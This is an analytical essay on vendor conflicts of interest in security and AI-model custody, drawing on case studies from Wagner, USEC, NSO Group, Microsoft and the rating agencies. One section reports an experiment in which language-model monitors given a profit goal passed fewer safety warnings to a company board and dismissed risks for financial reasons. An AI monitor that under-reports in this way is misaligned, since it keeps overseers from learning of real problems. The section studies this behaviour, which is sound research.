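The Russian mercenary group Wagner reportedly worked in Syria under terms much closer to a pure revenue share. An Associated Press story carried by Dawn described a 48-page contract between Syria's state oil company and Evro Polis, a Moscow firm that Russian journalists call a front for Wagner. Evro Polis was to receive 25% of the oil and gas proceeds from fields that its contractors captured from Islamic State and secured. AP could not authenticate the contract, but the Russian outlet Fontanka had reported the same deal.

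Other accounts differ on what the 25% was a share of. The Moscow Times (2017) calls it a share of profits, while The Bell's *Russian mercenary army financier made an oil deal with Syria* describes a claim to a quarter of all the oil and gas produced. Evro Polis would bear part of the cost of running the fields only if its share was of profits. It may not have paid for the fighting either. JAMnews' *This is why there are Russian mercenaries in Syria* reports that Syria was to pay for military operations separately, and *Russian Mercenaries Fight and Die in Botched Operation in Syria* mentions an apparent promise to pay the expenses in advance. If both reports are right, the company would have gained from almost any field it could take, however expensive the battle.

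These terms gave Wagner a strong reason to protect wells but no financial reason to protect people living far from them. AP expected the contractors to stay and guard the fields, according to Gulf News' *Thousands of Russian mercenaries fight in Syria*. The Moscow Times' *Russian Oil Deals in Syria Linked to Putin's Chef* (2020) cites an estimate by the newspaper Novaya Gazeta that companies belonging to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman behind Wagner, extracted $20 million of natural resources a month in Syria in 2018.

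A share in captured fields also rewards attacks on fields that somebody else holds. The Syrian government reportedly finalised a binding contract with Evgeny Prigozhin in January 2018, a few weeks before his mercenaries attacked an oilfield held by US forces (Meduza, *Syria reportedly signed a contract with Evgeny Prigozhin*, 2018). The timing suggests a link but doesn't establish that the share caused the attack.

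Civilians and prisoners had little protection from Wagner. In December 2021, the European Union sanctioned Wagner and Evro Polis over abuses that included torture and killings in several countries. One case behind the sanctions was the torture and killing of a Syrian army deserter in Homs province in 2017. Executive Outcomes has no comparable record, even though it may also have been paid in mineral rights. How the companies were paid therefore can't explain the whole difference. Wagner's relationship with the Russian state, its recruits and the war it was fighting probably all mattered.

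### Private military companies across African wars

Two companies are too few to separate the effect of pay from other factors. In *Private Military Companies, Opportunities, and Termination of Civil Wars in Africa*, Akcinaroglu and Radziszewski (2013) studied how private military companies affected the length of African civil wars between 1990 and 2008. In wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, they found that more competition among the companies a government hired made them more likely to perform well and help end the violence. A company without competitors can underperform and stay longer, which benefits it if it is paid monthly.

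Resource contracts can reverse that incentive. Akcinaroglu and Radziszewski argue that a company with extraction rights gains from a quick end to the fighting, because mines and wells produce more in peacetime. Like Olson's settled bandit, the company benefits when the territory is productive, which is a reason in favour of paying guards from the asset. But this reason applies to protecting the asset, not to restricting the use of force, since a study of how long wars last can't show whether such companies are careful about whom they shoot.

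The link with competition may also have another cause. A government that can afford several companies may be richer or more determined than one that hires a single company, and might win sooner anyway. *Private military companies in Africa*, a thesis, finds no relationship between the presence of these companies and the length of a war. That doesn't contradict the finding on competition, since the effects of useful and useless companies would cancel out in a simple count. *Buying peace*, which includes Sierra Leone among its cases, argues that companies that take part in combat can make the peace afterwards less stable.

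### USEC and Russian weapons uranium

The United States gave one company both a security mission and a competing business. In 1993, the US government agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads over 20 years, with Russia first diluting it into fuel for power stations. The deal was meant to eliminate bomb material that Russia was struggling to guard. The United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) made the purchases on the government's behalf, and also enriched uranium itself at plants in Kentucky and Ohio. The government owned USEC until July 1998, when it sold the company to private shareholders.

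For USEC, Russian fuel replaced fuel it could have made itself. Its plants were expensive to keep open however much they produced, so making one fewer unit saved little more than the cost of the electricity. With invented prices, if USEC pays Russia $85 for a unit and saves $60 by not making one, each purchase leaves it $25 worse off. USEC told its shareholders that the Russian purchases reduced production at its plants and so raised the cost of each unit they made. Unlike the armoury guard, USEC had to buy more rather than sell less to carry out its security task, but in both cases doing the job properly costs the company money.

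The economist Joseph Stiglitz, who had chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, opposed the sale. In *Globalization and Its Discontents* (2002), he argued that a for-profit USEC would have reason to keep Russian uranium out of the country. He also wrote that USEC had turned down a Russian offer of extra material and kept quiet about it. Thomas Neff, the physicist who first proposed buying the Russian uranium, made a similar case against privatisation in *Arms Control Today* in 1998. The government evidently knew about the problem. Two months before the sale, Clinton set up a committee to oversee USEC's handling of the uranium purchase, and a 1997 agreement allowed the government to replace USEC as agent at 30 days' notice.

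The conflict surfaced within about a year. In 1999, with market prices low, USEC asked for public money to offset its losses on the Russian fuel and considered giving up its role as agent. It stayed on, and the two governments later approved a new formula that tied the price to the market from 2003. As electricity became more expensive, the Russian fuel became cheap compared with USEC's own and came to supply about half of what the company sold, which gave USEC a commercial reason to want the shipments.

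The last shipment arrived in December 2013, completing the full 500 tonnes, enough for about 20,000 warheads. This is evidence that a conflicted vendor need not fail. It is weaker evidence that the conflict was harmless, because the government could threaten to replace USEC and the price had changed in the meantime. A buyer with no plants of its own might have bought more uranium or bought it sooner, but there is no way to check.

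### NSO Group and its customers

The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone and read its messages. NSO sells it to government agencies and says that it vets them and investigates reports of misuse. Israel's defence ministry must also license the exports. NSO owns the product it polices, so it has no separate owner to let down, but it still faces the armoury guard's choice because it earns money when it approves a customer and loses money when it cuts one off.

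NSO's own figures support the second premise. In its 2021 *Transparency and Responsibility Report*, it claimed to have turned down more than $300 million of sales after human rights reviews, and to have disconnected five customers since 2016 at a cost of more than $100 million in lost revenue. Outsiders can't easily check these numbers. If they are accurate, good oversight was very expensive, and NSO sometimes paid for it. NSO may also have exaggerated them, in which case it did less screening than it claimed. The figures also don't show how many doubtful customers it kept.

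A lawsuit WhatsApp filed in 2019 gives some idea of what NSO allowed. Attackers had used WhatsApp to target about 1,400 phones with Pegasus, including those of journalists and human rights activists. NSO had long maintained that its customers operated the spyware. In filings that became public in 2024, WhatsApp cited testimony from NSO employees to argue that a customer only had to enter a phone number and NSO's system did the rest. That December, a federal judge in California found NSO liable for breaking hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. In May 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million, nearly all of it punitive damages. That October, the judge cut the punitive damages to about $4 million and barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. NSO appealed.

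The court didn't rule on whether NSO's vetting was adequate, so its findings don't directly refute the figures on refused sales. But they do undermine the idea that NSO hands over a tool and has no further part in its use. If NSO's system carried out the attacks, the company had more opportunity to stop them than it had admitted.

A group of American investors took control of NSO in 2025. According to TechCrunch, the transparency report NSO published in January 2026 did not include the number of customers the company had rejected, suspended or cut off.

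### When future sales are enough

One objection to the armoury example is that a far-sighted vendor would refuse dangerous customers out of self-interest. It may lose its business if its customers cause a scandal, just as a guard who arms a bank robber may lose his job. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that strong pay for current output can work well when the agent also owns the asset's long-run value, because the agent then has a reason to protect it. Fast-food franchisees, for example, keep at least 90% of their sales after royalties, whereas managers of identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. The result covers only value that the agent owns, so it doesn't extend to harm to strangers.

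The objection can be put as a condition. Let *g* be what the vendor gains from a doubtful customer, *m* the chance that the customer misuses the asset, *q* the chance that someone traces the misuse to the vendor, and *W* the future profit the vendor would then lose. A vendor that pays no damages refuses the customer if

*mqW > g*

As in the earlier example of the customer with a 2% chance of misuse, the size of the harm matters only to the extent that it makes discovery more likely or the punishment heavier. That example assumed that any misuse would be discovered. If it were discovered only half the time, twice as much revenue would have to be at stake.

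The condition is easiest to meet when customers dislike misuse. Private military companies work for a client who usually wants the war to end. *Local Competition and PMSCs' Behavior in Civil Wars*, a chapter from a later book by Akcinaroglu and Radziszewski, argues that rival companies in the same war monitor each other, so a company that underperforms risks losing future contracts. By contrast, a government that buys NSO's product to spy on journalists is itself the one misusing it. It won't leave a vendor for asking too few questions, and may well choose the vendor for that reason.

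Outsiders can still penalize the vendor, but this may take years. In 2016, researchers at the Citizen Lab in Toronto linked NSO's Pegasus spyware to an attack on a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates. The US government put NSO on a trade blacklist in November 2021, after five more years of sales. A vendor that had foreseen the blacklisting would have weighed it against what it could earn in the meantime.

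The blacklisting also reduced the value of NSO's future business, which weakened its reason to be careful. The *Financial Times* reported in 2022 that, as the company ran short of cash, its chief executive proposed selling again to customers it had previously considered too risky. In terms of the condition, *W* had fallen and the company needed *g* more urgently. Fear of losing future sales therefore restrains a profitable vendor with a long future more than it restrains one already in trouble.

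The vendor also has some influence over *q*, because it often holds the best records of what its customers did and can decide how closely to look at them.

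## Who finds and reports a failure

The third premise, that others cannot fully see how well the vendor oversees, covers hidden effort, hidden failures and hidden knowledge of failures, and each needs a different remedy. Suppose somebody copies the model's weights on a Tuesday night. The owner may not know about the theft, or whether the vendor's analysts were reading the access logs that night. If the analysts notice the strange traffic on Friday and work out what happened, the owner may not know that they found out. An inspector who sits with the analysts for a week can judge their effort and still miss the theft. A separate monitor on the network might catch the theft but would reveal little about how hard the analysts work. The owner would need the vendor's internal messages or an employee willing to talk to learn what the vendor knew on Friday.

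The models of Ross and of Ding and Yurcik deal with hidden effort by tying pay to results, which doesn't work if nobody knows the result. An AI model still runs after someone copies it, so a year with an undiscovered theft looks the same as a year without one.

### Why a vendor might not look

Penalties for theft give the vendor a reason not to look for one. Suppose the vendor must pay $100 million for any theft that comes to light, and outsiders discover one theft in ten without its help, for instance because the stolen model turns up on the internet. A vendor that never looks expects to pay $10 million per theft. A vendor that finds and reports every theft pays the full $100 million each time, plus the analysts' wages. In general, with a penalty *P*, a chance *u* that outsiders discover the theft and a chance *n* that the vendor discovers one they missed, a theft costs the vendor on average

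*P[u + (1 − u)n]*

which rises with *n*. The vendor doesn't have to conceal anything to keep this cost down. It can move the analysts to other work, and then it has nothing to report.

A vendor also has less reason to prevent thefts that may never be discovered. In the earlier example, $1 million of custody work cut the risk of theft by two percentage points, so the vendor would pay for it if a theft cost it more than $50 million. That assumed every theft came to light. If only one in ten does, the penalty has to exceed $500 million to justify the same work, and that may be more than the vendor can pay.

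A revenue share gives the vendor a reason to catch an intruder before he steals the weights, but the vendor has less to gain from discovering the theft afterward. The conflict of interest is worse when the vendor looks for misuse by customers, because it may have to cut off a paying customer if it finds any.

The owner could charge the vendor a smaller penalty for a theft if the vendor reports it itself. With a reduced penalty of $5 million, the vendor in the example would save an expected $5 million on each theft it found. But thefts are rare. If the chance of one is 1% a year, the saving is worth $50,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for a single analyst. The owner would probably also have to require a certain amount of monitoring and check that the vendor does it, which brings back the problem of hidden effort.

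### One security provider or two

*Outsourcing Information Security* (Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2014) models this problem. It assumes that neither the client nor its security provider perfectly observes whether a breach has occurred, and that finding one often takes specialised work. Security therefore requires both prevention and detection, which clients usually buy from the same company. The paper shows that this arrangement gives the provider a significant disincentive to put effort into detection.

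Some security experts recommend hiring a second company to detect breaches. Because that company isn't responsible for preventing breaches, it isn't at fault when one happens. Its work also makes the first company more careful. If the second company catches 40% of the thefts that outsiders miss, the share of thefts discovered rises from 10% to 46%. Under the $100 million penalty, a theft then costs the first company $46 million on average, so cutting the risk of theft by two percentage points saves it an average of $920,000, up from $200,000.

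Bob Fetterman, who ran a 15-person software company, chose a web host whose network was monitored by a separate firm. In eWeek's *Managed security deals leave networks vulnerable*, he said that a provider that was doing something wrong would "probably not" tell its client.

However, Cezar and her co-authors find that splitting the work creates new conflicts of interest between the client and the two providers, and can leave the client worse off than hiring one company would. One likely source of conflict is the detecting company's pay. On a flat fee, it has little reason to look hard. If the client pays it for each breach it finds, it earns nothing when prevention works and has a reason to report doubtful cases as breaches.

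The client also loses complementarity, the model's term for one job making the other easier. The people who set up the servers know which large transfer at 3 a.m. is a routine backup, and the people who investigate break-ins learn which weakness to fix first. Two companies could share what they know, but the one responsible for prevention would be helping the other find its mistakes.

*Outsourcing Information Security* proposes a third contract and finds it better than both of these in various respects. A press summary of the 2010 conference version, reposted in G5 Cybersecurity's *Want Better Security?*, describes one variant that penalises the provider for a breach but rewards it for being the one to reveal it. This lets the same provider both prevent and detect breaches. The reward has to be smaller than the penalty, or the provider would profit from the breaches it reveals.

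Whether a client should use one company or two should depend on how much the two jobs help each other. If they help little, the client loses little by using a second company, and doing so removes the worst conflict of interest. For a hosted AI model they probably help a lot, because good detection requires access to the servers that hold the weights. Giving a second company that access also gives thieves another company to break into. A monitor limited to the traffic leaving the building would be safer but would miss more.

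Contracts can make it easier for a vendor to conceal what it knows about a failure. According to Compliance Week's *Cybersecurity terms in third party contracts*, agreements with security providers often let the provider control the investigation of a breach and what anyone says about it, and some forbid the client to run its own investigation. The client usually still has to notify regulators, even though it may know about the breach only from the provider's account.

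### When both sides can neglect security

A security failure can result from the client's carelessness. In 2013, the retailer Target lost more than 100 million customer records in a breach that cost it $148 million. *Bilateral Liability-Based Contracts in Information Security Outsourcing* (Hui, Ke and colleagues, 2019) cites a report that Target's security vendor, FireEye, had detected the attack and alerted Target, which failed to act. An owner that hires a vendor to guard an AI model can also be careless, for example by giving too many of its staff access to the weights.

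Economists call the problem double moral hazard when each side can hide its effort from the other. Lee, Geng and Raghunathan (2013) analyse it in *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard*. The usual refund covers part of the client's loss from a breach. If the loss is $10 million and the refund is 40%, the provider takes precautions as if a breach would cost $4 million, and the client as if it would cost $6 million. The best result for the two together requires each of them to act as if the whole $10 million were at stake. No refund achieves that, because raising one side's stake lowers the other's by the same amount.

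The provider could instead pay $10 million to a charity after each breach. The provider would then have the full loss at stake, and so would the client, because it would get no refund. But Lee and his co-authors show that payments to outsiders don't solve the problem either. The provider and the client write the contract, and every dollar paid to the charity reduces their combined wealth, so they have a reason to leave the payment out.

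Their own solution, which they call a multilateral contract, makes the provider pay its other clients when one client is breached. Suppose it protects two companies, A and B, and either would lose $10 million in a breach. If thieves break into A, the provider pays $10 million to B and nothing to A, so A and the provider each lose $10 million. The provider recovers the money through a higher fixed fee, which B will accept because it can expect such a payment from time to time. If thieves break into both, each company receives $10 million for the other's breach.

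With five clients, the provider would divide the $10 million for each breach among the four others, $2.5 million apiece. Payments for several breaches add up. Dividing the money is harder when one client's carelessness endangers the rest, for instance because a virus spreads between them. B receives money when A is breached, so it might then neglect precautions that protect A. Lee and his co-authors find that a different set of payments can still give everyone the right incentives.

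The contract needs at least two clients. A vendor that hosts models for several developers would qualify, but those developers are often competitors, and the contract would have the uncomfortable effect of paying each a large sum whenever thieves stole from one of the others.

Hui and colleagues examined the contracts of eight security providers and found none that paid other clients. The remedies were also small. Dell SecureWorks offered a thirtieth of the monthly charge, and BT offered at most half of the monthly charge. Several providers paid only if the client had met its own obligations, such as keeping its contact details accurate.

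Hui and colleagues propose their own contract based on that last condition, in which the provider compensates the client only if the client's effort reached an agreed threshold. The client then takes enough care to qualify, so the provider bears the loss and takes care as well. This contract works better than the multilateral contract when the provider's liability is limited, as a vendor's usually is. Someone must check the client's effort after a breach, and a provider that does this itself can save money by judging that the effort fell below the threshold.

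All of these contracts depend on breaches being discovered and reported. They make breaches more expensive for the provider, which gives it more reason to prevent them but also more reason not to find them. The multilateral contract also gives a client no money for reporting a breach it discovers, whereas a refund would. The clients that would be paid have no way of knowing about the breach.

### Microsoft's email logs

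In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. All of them used Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The hackers had a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the tokens that prove a user's identity. Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021.

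The State Department discovered the 2023 break-in to Microsoft's email service before Microsoft did, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents. The department's security team had written its own rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to search a log of who had opened which mailbox. On 16 June the rule set off several alerts. It had raised false alarms before, but the team investigated and called Microsoft the same day. Microsoft took about ten days to confirm the intrusion. The hackers had been in some mailboxes for at least six weeks and had taken about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

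The department could read that log only because it had bought a more expensive licence. Customers on cheaper plans had no access to it and couldn't have written the same rule. Microsoft, which also sells security products, ran the service, lost control of the key and charged extra for the record that exposed the intrusion. A client's ability to see its vendor's failures therefore depends partly on what the vendor includes in the price.

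The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies provide a minimum standard of logs to everyone at no extra charge. In July 2023, soon after the intrusion became public, Microsoft announced that it would provide more of its logs for free.

Nothing in the Board's findings suggests that Microsoft charged for logs to hide its failures. Storing logs costs money, and companies often reserve advanced features for customers who pay more. The Board blamed a corporate culture that gave security too low a priority, and found that other cloud companies had security controls Microsoft lacked. Those companies also earn money from the services they secure, so the business model can't be the whole explanation.

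On 6 September 2023, Microsoft published a blog post about the likely root cause of the intrusion. In November it acknowledged to the Board that the post was inaccurate because it still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. It corrected the post on 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so. For more than three months, customers could read an explanation that Microsoft knew was wrong. The Board criticised the delay but didn't establish the reason for it.

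A legal duty to report might shorten such gaps, but the theoretical support for it is qualified. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) summarises a model by Laube and Böhme in which firms must report breaches to an authority that audits them and penalises those that don't report. Society gains only under certain conditions, including that one firm's security strongly affects others' and that reporting costs little. The theft of a powerful AI model could endanger many other people, which favours a duty to report, but admitting to it could cost the vendor a lot of business. An audit also can't find information the vendor avoided collecting.

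### AI monitors with a profit goal

Security firms increasingly use AI to read logs and decide which alerts a person should see, and these firms also write the AI's instructions. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested what happens when such instructions include a profit goal.

In 3,600 trials, So had eight language models review documents for a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each document contained a warning sign and a reassuring explanation from one of the company's experts. In one, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator noted that the number was still below the threshold for telling the board. In some trials, the models received only a job description and company policies. In others, they also read that their main objective was to maximise profitability, and that they would be judged both on leaving routine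 matters alone and on catching serious ones.

The models recommended telling the board in 60.5% of cases when they had the profit goal, compared with 74.4% when they didn't. With the goal, they also accepted the expert's reassurance more often, by 6.8 percentage points, and rated the problems as less severe. They sometimes called a problem minor, which they almost never did without the goal. They acknowledged the risk in their written reasoning in more than 99% of cases whether or not they had the goal, but they gave financial reasons for dismissing it more often when they did.

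The models may simply have been following instructions. In reply, So argues that an equally forceful safety goal had almost no effect, whereas a model that was only following instructions should have become more cautious. This reply isn't conclusive, because the company policies in every version already told the models to escalate worrying safety trends, so a safety goal may have added little. The dispute hardly matters to the owner, since fewer warnings reach people either way. If a vendor's monitor behaved like the average model in the experiment, about 139 of every 1,000 borderline cases would no longer reach the board, even though no employee had decided to hide them.

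The experiment differed greatly from monitoring at a real vendor. The company was fictional, each model received a single document, and none of the documents concerned stolen models or suspicious customers. The effect appeared only in borderline cases, and every model escalated clear emergencies with or without the profit goal. The severity ratings are harder to interpret than the drop in escalation, because a model might have rated severity by the effect on the business.

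Results also varied widely around the average. Two models, OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, became over 15 points more permissive, while those from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba barely changed. In a small follow-up test, the effect on o4-mini fell from about 20 points to 3 when the model was set to reason for longer. All eight models date from 2025, so newer ones might behave differently.

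An owner can check an AI monitor in ways it can't check a human guard. It can read the monitor's instructions and run the monitor twice on the same records, once with the profit goal and once without. It can also plant records of a fake theft and see whether the monitor issues a warning. But the vendor controls the monitor, so the owner would need a contractual right to run these checks.

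## Liability and reputation as checks on the vendor

A vendor may lose little even when everyone knows it failed. If an investigator proves that thieves copied a model's weights because the vendor ignored its own alarms, the vendor's loss depends on how much the owner and the victims can collect from it and how many customers leave. Under the fourth premise, that loss is smaller than the harm.

### The judgment-proof problem

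A wrongdoer is judgment proof if it can't pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects behaviour before an accident. Someone with $30,000 treats the risk of a $100,000 liability exactly like the risk of a $30,000 one, because he would lose everything he has either way.

A vendor worth $500 million that could cause $10 billion of harm is in the same position. It can't lose more than $500 million, so it gives the harm at most 5% of its true weight. In the payoff formula, this means *L*, the share of outside harm that the vendor pays for, is at most 0.05. If the possible harm were $100 billion, *L* would be at most 0.005.

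Liability is therefore weakest against the largest disasters. The doubtful customer in the earlier example brought the vendor $2 million and had a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. A fully liable vendor worth $500 million would expect to pay 2% of $500 million, or $10 million, and would refuse the sale. Now suppose the customer has a 0.2% chance of causing $10 billion of harm instead. The expected harm is still $20 million, but the vendor expects to pay only $1 million, so it makes the sale.

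Shavell distinguishes between taking on a business that is too dangerous and running it too carelessly. For example, an electricity company with $100 million of assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses, and may then spend too little on safety once the plant is open. In his model, a firm chooses a level of care *x*, measured by its cost, and the chance of an accident *p(x)* falls as care rises. If an accident does harm *h*, society wants the firm to minimise *x + p(x)h*, so the firm should add care until

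*−p′(x)h = 1*

Spending on care is socially optimal when the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm. A risk-neutral firm whose assets *y* are smaller than the potential harm *h* spends less than this, because it can lose no more than *y*. It chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise *x + p(x)y*, where *p(x)* is the probability of the harm, and stops at *−p′(x)y = 1*. For a vendor with $500 million in assets and a potential harm of $10 billion, *h* is 20 times *y*, so the vendor stops while another dollar of care would still prevent $20 of expected harm.

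Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell finds that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence, because a firm that takes proper care escapes liability entirely. Suppose the most a vendor can pay is $500 million, and precautions would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 0.3% to 0.1%. Under strict liability, the precautions save the vendor 0.2% of $500 million, or $1 million a year. Under negligence, they save it 0.3% of $500 million, or $1.5 million, because it no longer pays if the disaster happens. If the precautions cost $1.2 million, the vendor would take them only under negligence. If they cost $2 million, it would skip them under either rule, although they prevent $20 million of expected harm.

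This ranking of the two rules depends on Shavell's assumption that care takes effort but doesn't use up the firm's money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, as guards and monitoring software do, strict liability can produce more care than negligence. Shavell recognised that spending on care leaves a firm with less to pay victims, but considered the effect unimportant. Another weakness of a negligence rule is that a court must establish how careful the vendor was, which outsiders can't easily see, according to the third premise.

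### Insurance and contractual caps

Insurance could pay victims what the vendor can't, but the vendor has little reason to buy it. If the $500 million vendor insured itself for $10 billion, 95% of the premium would pay for damages it would never have paid itself. Shavell proves that a risk-neutral firm in this position buys no insurance. A firm that dislikes risk buys some only if its assets are above a certain level.

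A government could make insurance compulsory. In Shavell's model, the effect on care depends on what the insurer can observe. If the insurer can see how careful the vendor is and sets the premium to match, a careless vendor pays more every year and has the right incentive to take care. If the insurer can't see it, full insurance removes any financial reason to be careful, and the vendor may take less care than it would with only its own assets at risk. An insurer could easily confirm that the vendor had installed tamper-resistant servers, but it would struggle to find out how closely analysts read the access logs. Shavell's example is an insurer that can't tell how well a nuclear plant trains its operators.

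Compulsory insurance can still be useful when the insurer can't observe how careful a firm is. The premium reflects the average danger of the business, so a firm that can't earn enough to cover it will stay out. That would discourage a vendor from hosting a model whose expected harm exceeds its value, though it wouldn't make the remaining vendors any more careful.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares this with a rule that firms must own a certain amount before they can enter a dangerous business. Such a rule gives firms more to lose but also keeps out poorer firms that would have behaved responsibly. A chemical plant's expected losses might be only $100,000, with a worst case of several million. A firm willing to pay the $100,000 should be free to run the plant, but a $2 million asset requirement might exclude it. For AI, a requirement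 large enough to cover a $10 billion disaster would leave hosting to a few of the largest technology companies.

A contract can cap a vendor's liability far below its assets. ISG's account of security contracts described caps on what the provider owes its own client. Amazon Web Services' standard customer agreement, for instance, limits the company's liability to what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months. Software developers often go further. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes software offered "as is", under contracts that disclaim all liability and that consumers have little power to negotiate.

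Suppose the owner pays the vendor $25 million a year in fees, and the contract caps damages at one year's fees. In the earlier example, a theft would have to cost the vendor $50 million to justify $1 million of custody work. Liability alone would therefore not justify the work under this cap, even if the vendor could afford to pay for the whole loss. Owners may still have good reasons to accept such caps, because a vendor that had to cover every loss would charge much more, and some thefts are the owner's own fault.

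A cap binds only the people who signed the contract, so other people harmed by a stolen model could still sue the vendor. But the contract may also require the owner to reimburse the vendor for those people's claims, which would lower *L* further.

### Custodian banks and the Sigma notes

Pension funds usually keep their shares and bonds with a custodian bank, whose basic job is safekeeping. Many custodians also lend these securities to traders, who hand over cash as collateral. The bank invests the cash until the securities come back and keeps a cut of the income. The client typically receives the rest but, under the contract, bears any loss on the investment, even though the bank may be rich enough to cover it.

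Suppose the bank holds $100 million of collateral and keeps 30% of the income. Safe government bills would earn $200,000 a year after expenses, while riskier notes would earn $500,000 but have a 1% chance of losing half their value. The bank would earn $60,000 from the bills and $150,000 from the notes, so it prefers the notes. The client would receive $210,000 more from the notes, but its expected loss on them is $500,000, so it would be better off with the bills.

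JPMorgan ran a lending programme of this kind. It put about $500 million of its clients' cash collateral into notes issued by Sigma Finance, a $27 billion investment fund that once had triple-A credit ratings, according to *JPMorgan to pay $150 million over failed Sigma SIV* (International Business Times). Sigma collapsed on 30 September 2008. Its other creditors seized more than $25 billion of its assets, leaving about $1.9 billion to secure $6.2 billion of notes, according to *AFTRA Retirement Fund reaches settlement with JP Morgan* (Los Angeles Times, 2012). That covered at most 31 cents of each dollar owed to noteholders.

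Three pension funds sued on behalf of the clients, alleging that JPMorgan's analysts had become worried about Sigma but that the bank never tried to sell the notes. They also alleged that in February 2008 the bank began lending to Sigma without telling these clients, for fees of more than $228 million, according to PLANSPONSOR, a publication for managers of retirement plans. The loans were repurchase agreements, in which the borrower hands over assets and promises to buy them back. The lender can keep the assets if the borrower fails, so the bank had better protection than its clients did as noteholders.

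According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's summary, the clients accused JPMorgan of managing their money imprudently and of disloyalty, which covers conflicts of interest. In August 2011, the court held that the bank had not breached its duty of loyalty. Seven months later, the two sides asked the court to approve a $150 million settlement, according to BenefitsPRO's *JPMorgan settles ERISA class action* (2012). GlobalCapital's *Judge OKs JPM Securities-Lending Settlement* reported that the judge approved it.

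If the noteholders recovered all of the $1.9 billion, the clients lost about $347 million on their $500 million of notes, and the settlement covered less than half of that loss. The alleged $228 million in fees was also larger than the settlement, although fees aren't the same as profit. The bank may therefore have made money overall from its dealings with Sigma.

The case is weaker evidence that the bank's cut of the income caused the bad investment. The parties settled before a trial could establish whether the bank had been imprudent, and many investors who bore their own losses also trusted triple-A ratings in 2007. The ruling on loyalty suggests that clients can't rely on courts to treat every conflict of interest as a breach of duty, so an owner who wants the vendor to share in losses is safer writing that into the contract.

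### When reputation disciplines a vendor

A careless vendor may lose future business worth far more than any damages. Ding and Yurcik, whose first model of security contracts tied pay to results, studied this possibility in a second model in 2005 with another co-author. In that model, a provider that secretly does less work saves money now but risks the reputation it needs to win clients. The stronger the effect of reputation, the less the best contract has to tie pay to results, because the provider already stands to lose business if its results are poor.

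Reputation doesn't fully replace performance pay in their model. If a provider's service improves a great deal as it takes on more clients, the best contract still ties pay to results, even when reputation matters a lot. They think this is true of internet security, where a provider that watches many networks can learn about an attack on one client and protect the rest.

Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely bonds are to be repaid, provide a harder test. Since the 1970s, the big agencies have mainly charged the companies that issue the bonds, and those companies want high ratings. The agencies usually defend this by saying that nobody would pay for a rating that investors had stopped believing.

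Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the Raters*, examined this defence with a model of a single agency over many periods. The agency knows whether a complex security is good or bad. Investors don't, and they are also unsure whether the agency always tells the truth or does so only when that is profitable. The issuer pays the fee only if the rating is good enough for the security to sell, so an honest agency earns nothing from a bad security. An agency that gives a bad security a good rating collects the fee, but if the security then fails, investors realise the agency lied, and the agency loses its future income.

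An invented example shows why other business matters. Each year, one issuer offers a rating agency $10 million for a good rating on a complex security, and half of these securities are bad. If the agency gives a bad security a good rating, it has a 20% chance of being exposed. It values its future at five times its average yearly income. An honest agency averages $5 million a year from complex securities, plus some amount *Z* from other business, such as rating ordinary company bonds. Lying about a bad security earns it $10 million, but the expected cost is 20% of five times ($5 million + *Z*), which is $5 million + *Z*. The agency therefore stays honest only if *Z* is at least $5 million, or half of its average income. If the fees for complex securities double, *Z* must double too.

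The paper's main result is that reputation keeps the agency honest only if a large enough fraction of its income comes from sources other than complex products. Otherwise, it is too lenient at least some of the time. It may be strict while it builds up trust and lenient once investors believe it, so a good reputation can be a warning that an agency has trust it could exploit.

The years before the financial crisis fit this account. The US government's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) found that Moody's revenue from rating complex structured products grew from $199 million in 2000 (a third of its total revenue) to $887 million in 2006 (44%). Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. These figures don't prove that the fees caused the high ratings, because house prices also fell further than the agency's models had allowed for, which would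 have hurt an honest agency too.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) makes a cleaner comparison using an earlier period. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until 1974. The study compared the ratings both agencies gave to the same set of roughly 800 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Anything that made bonds safer or riskier in those years should have affected both agencies' ratings, so Moody's ratings serve as a benchmark for how S&P's ratings changed once it charged issuers.

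While S&P charged investors, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose for bonds on which S&P could expect higher fees and for bonds of lower credit quality, where an issuer has more to gain from leniency. If S&P had decided that it had been too harsh on everyone, its ratings should have risen more evenly. These results don't establish which ratings were more accurate, but they suggest that S&P's reputation, built over decades, didn't stop its ratings from changing when the payer changed.

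The same reasoning applies to an AI vendor that screens the customers who pay it. Its "other business" acts as a check only to the extent that those customers would leave if they learned that the vendor had approved a dangerous customer. A retailer that rents the vendor's servers might leave after a theft of its own data but stay after another customer used the vendor's AI model to attack a hospital.

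### Customers who pay for safety

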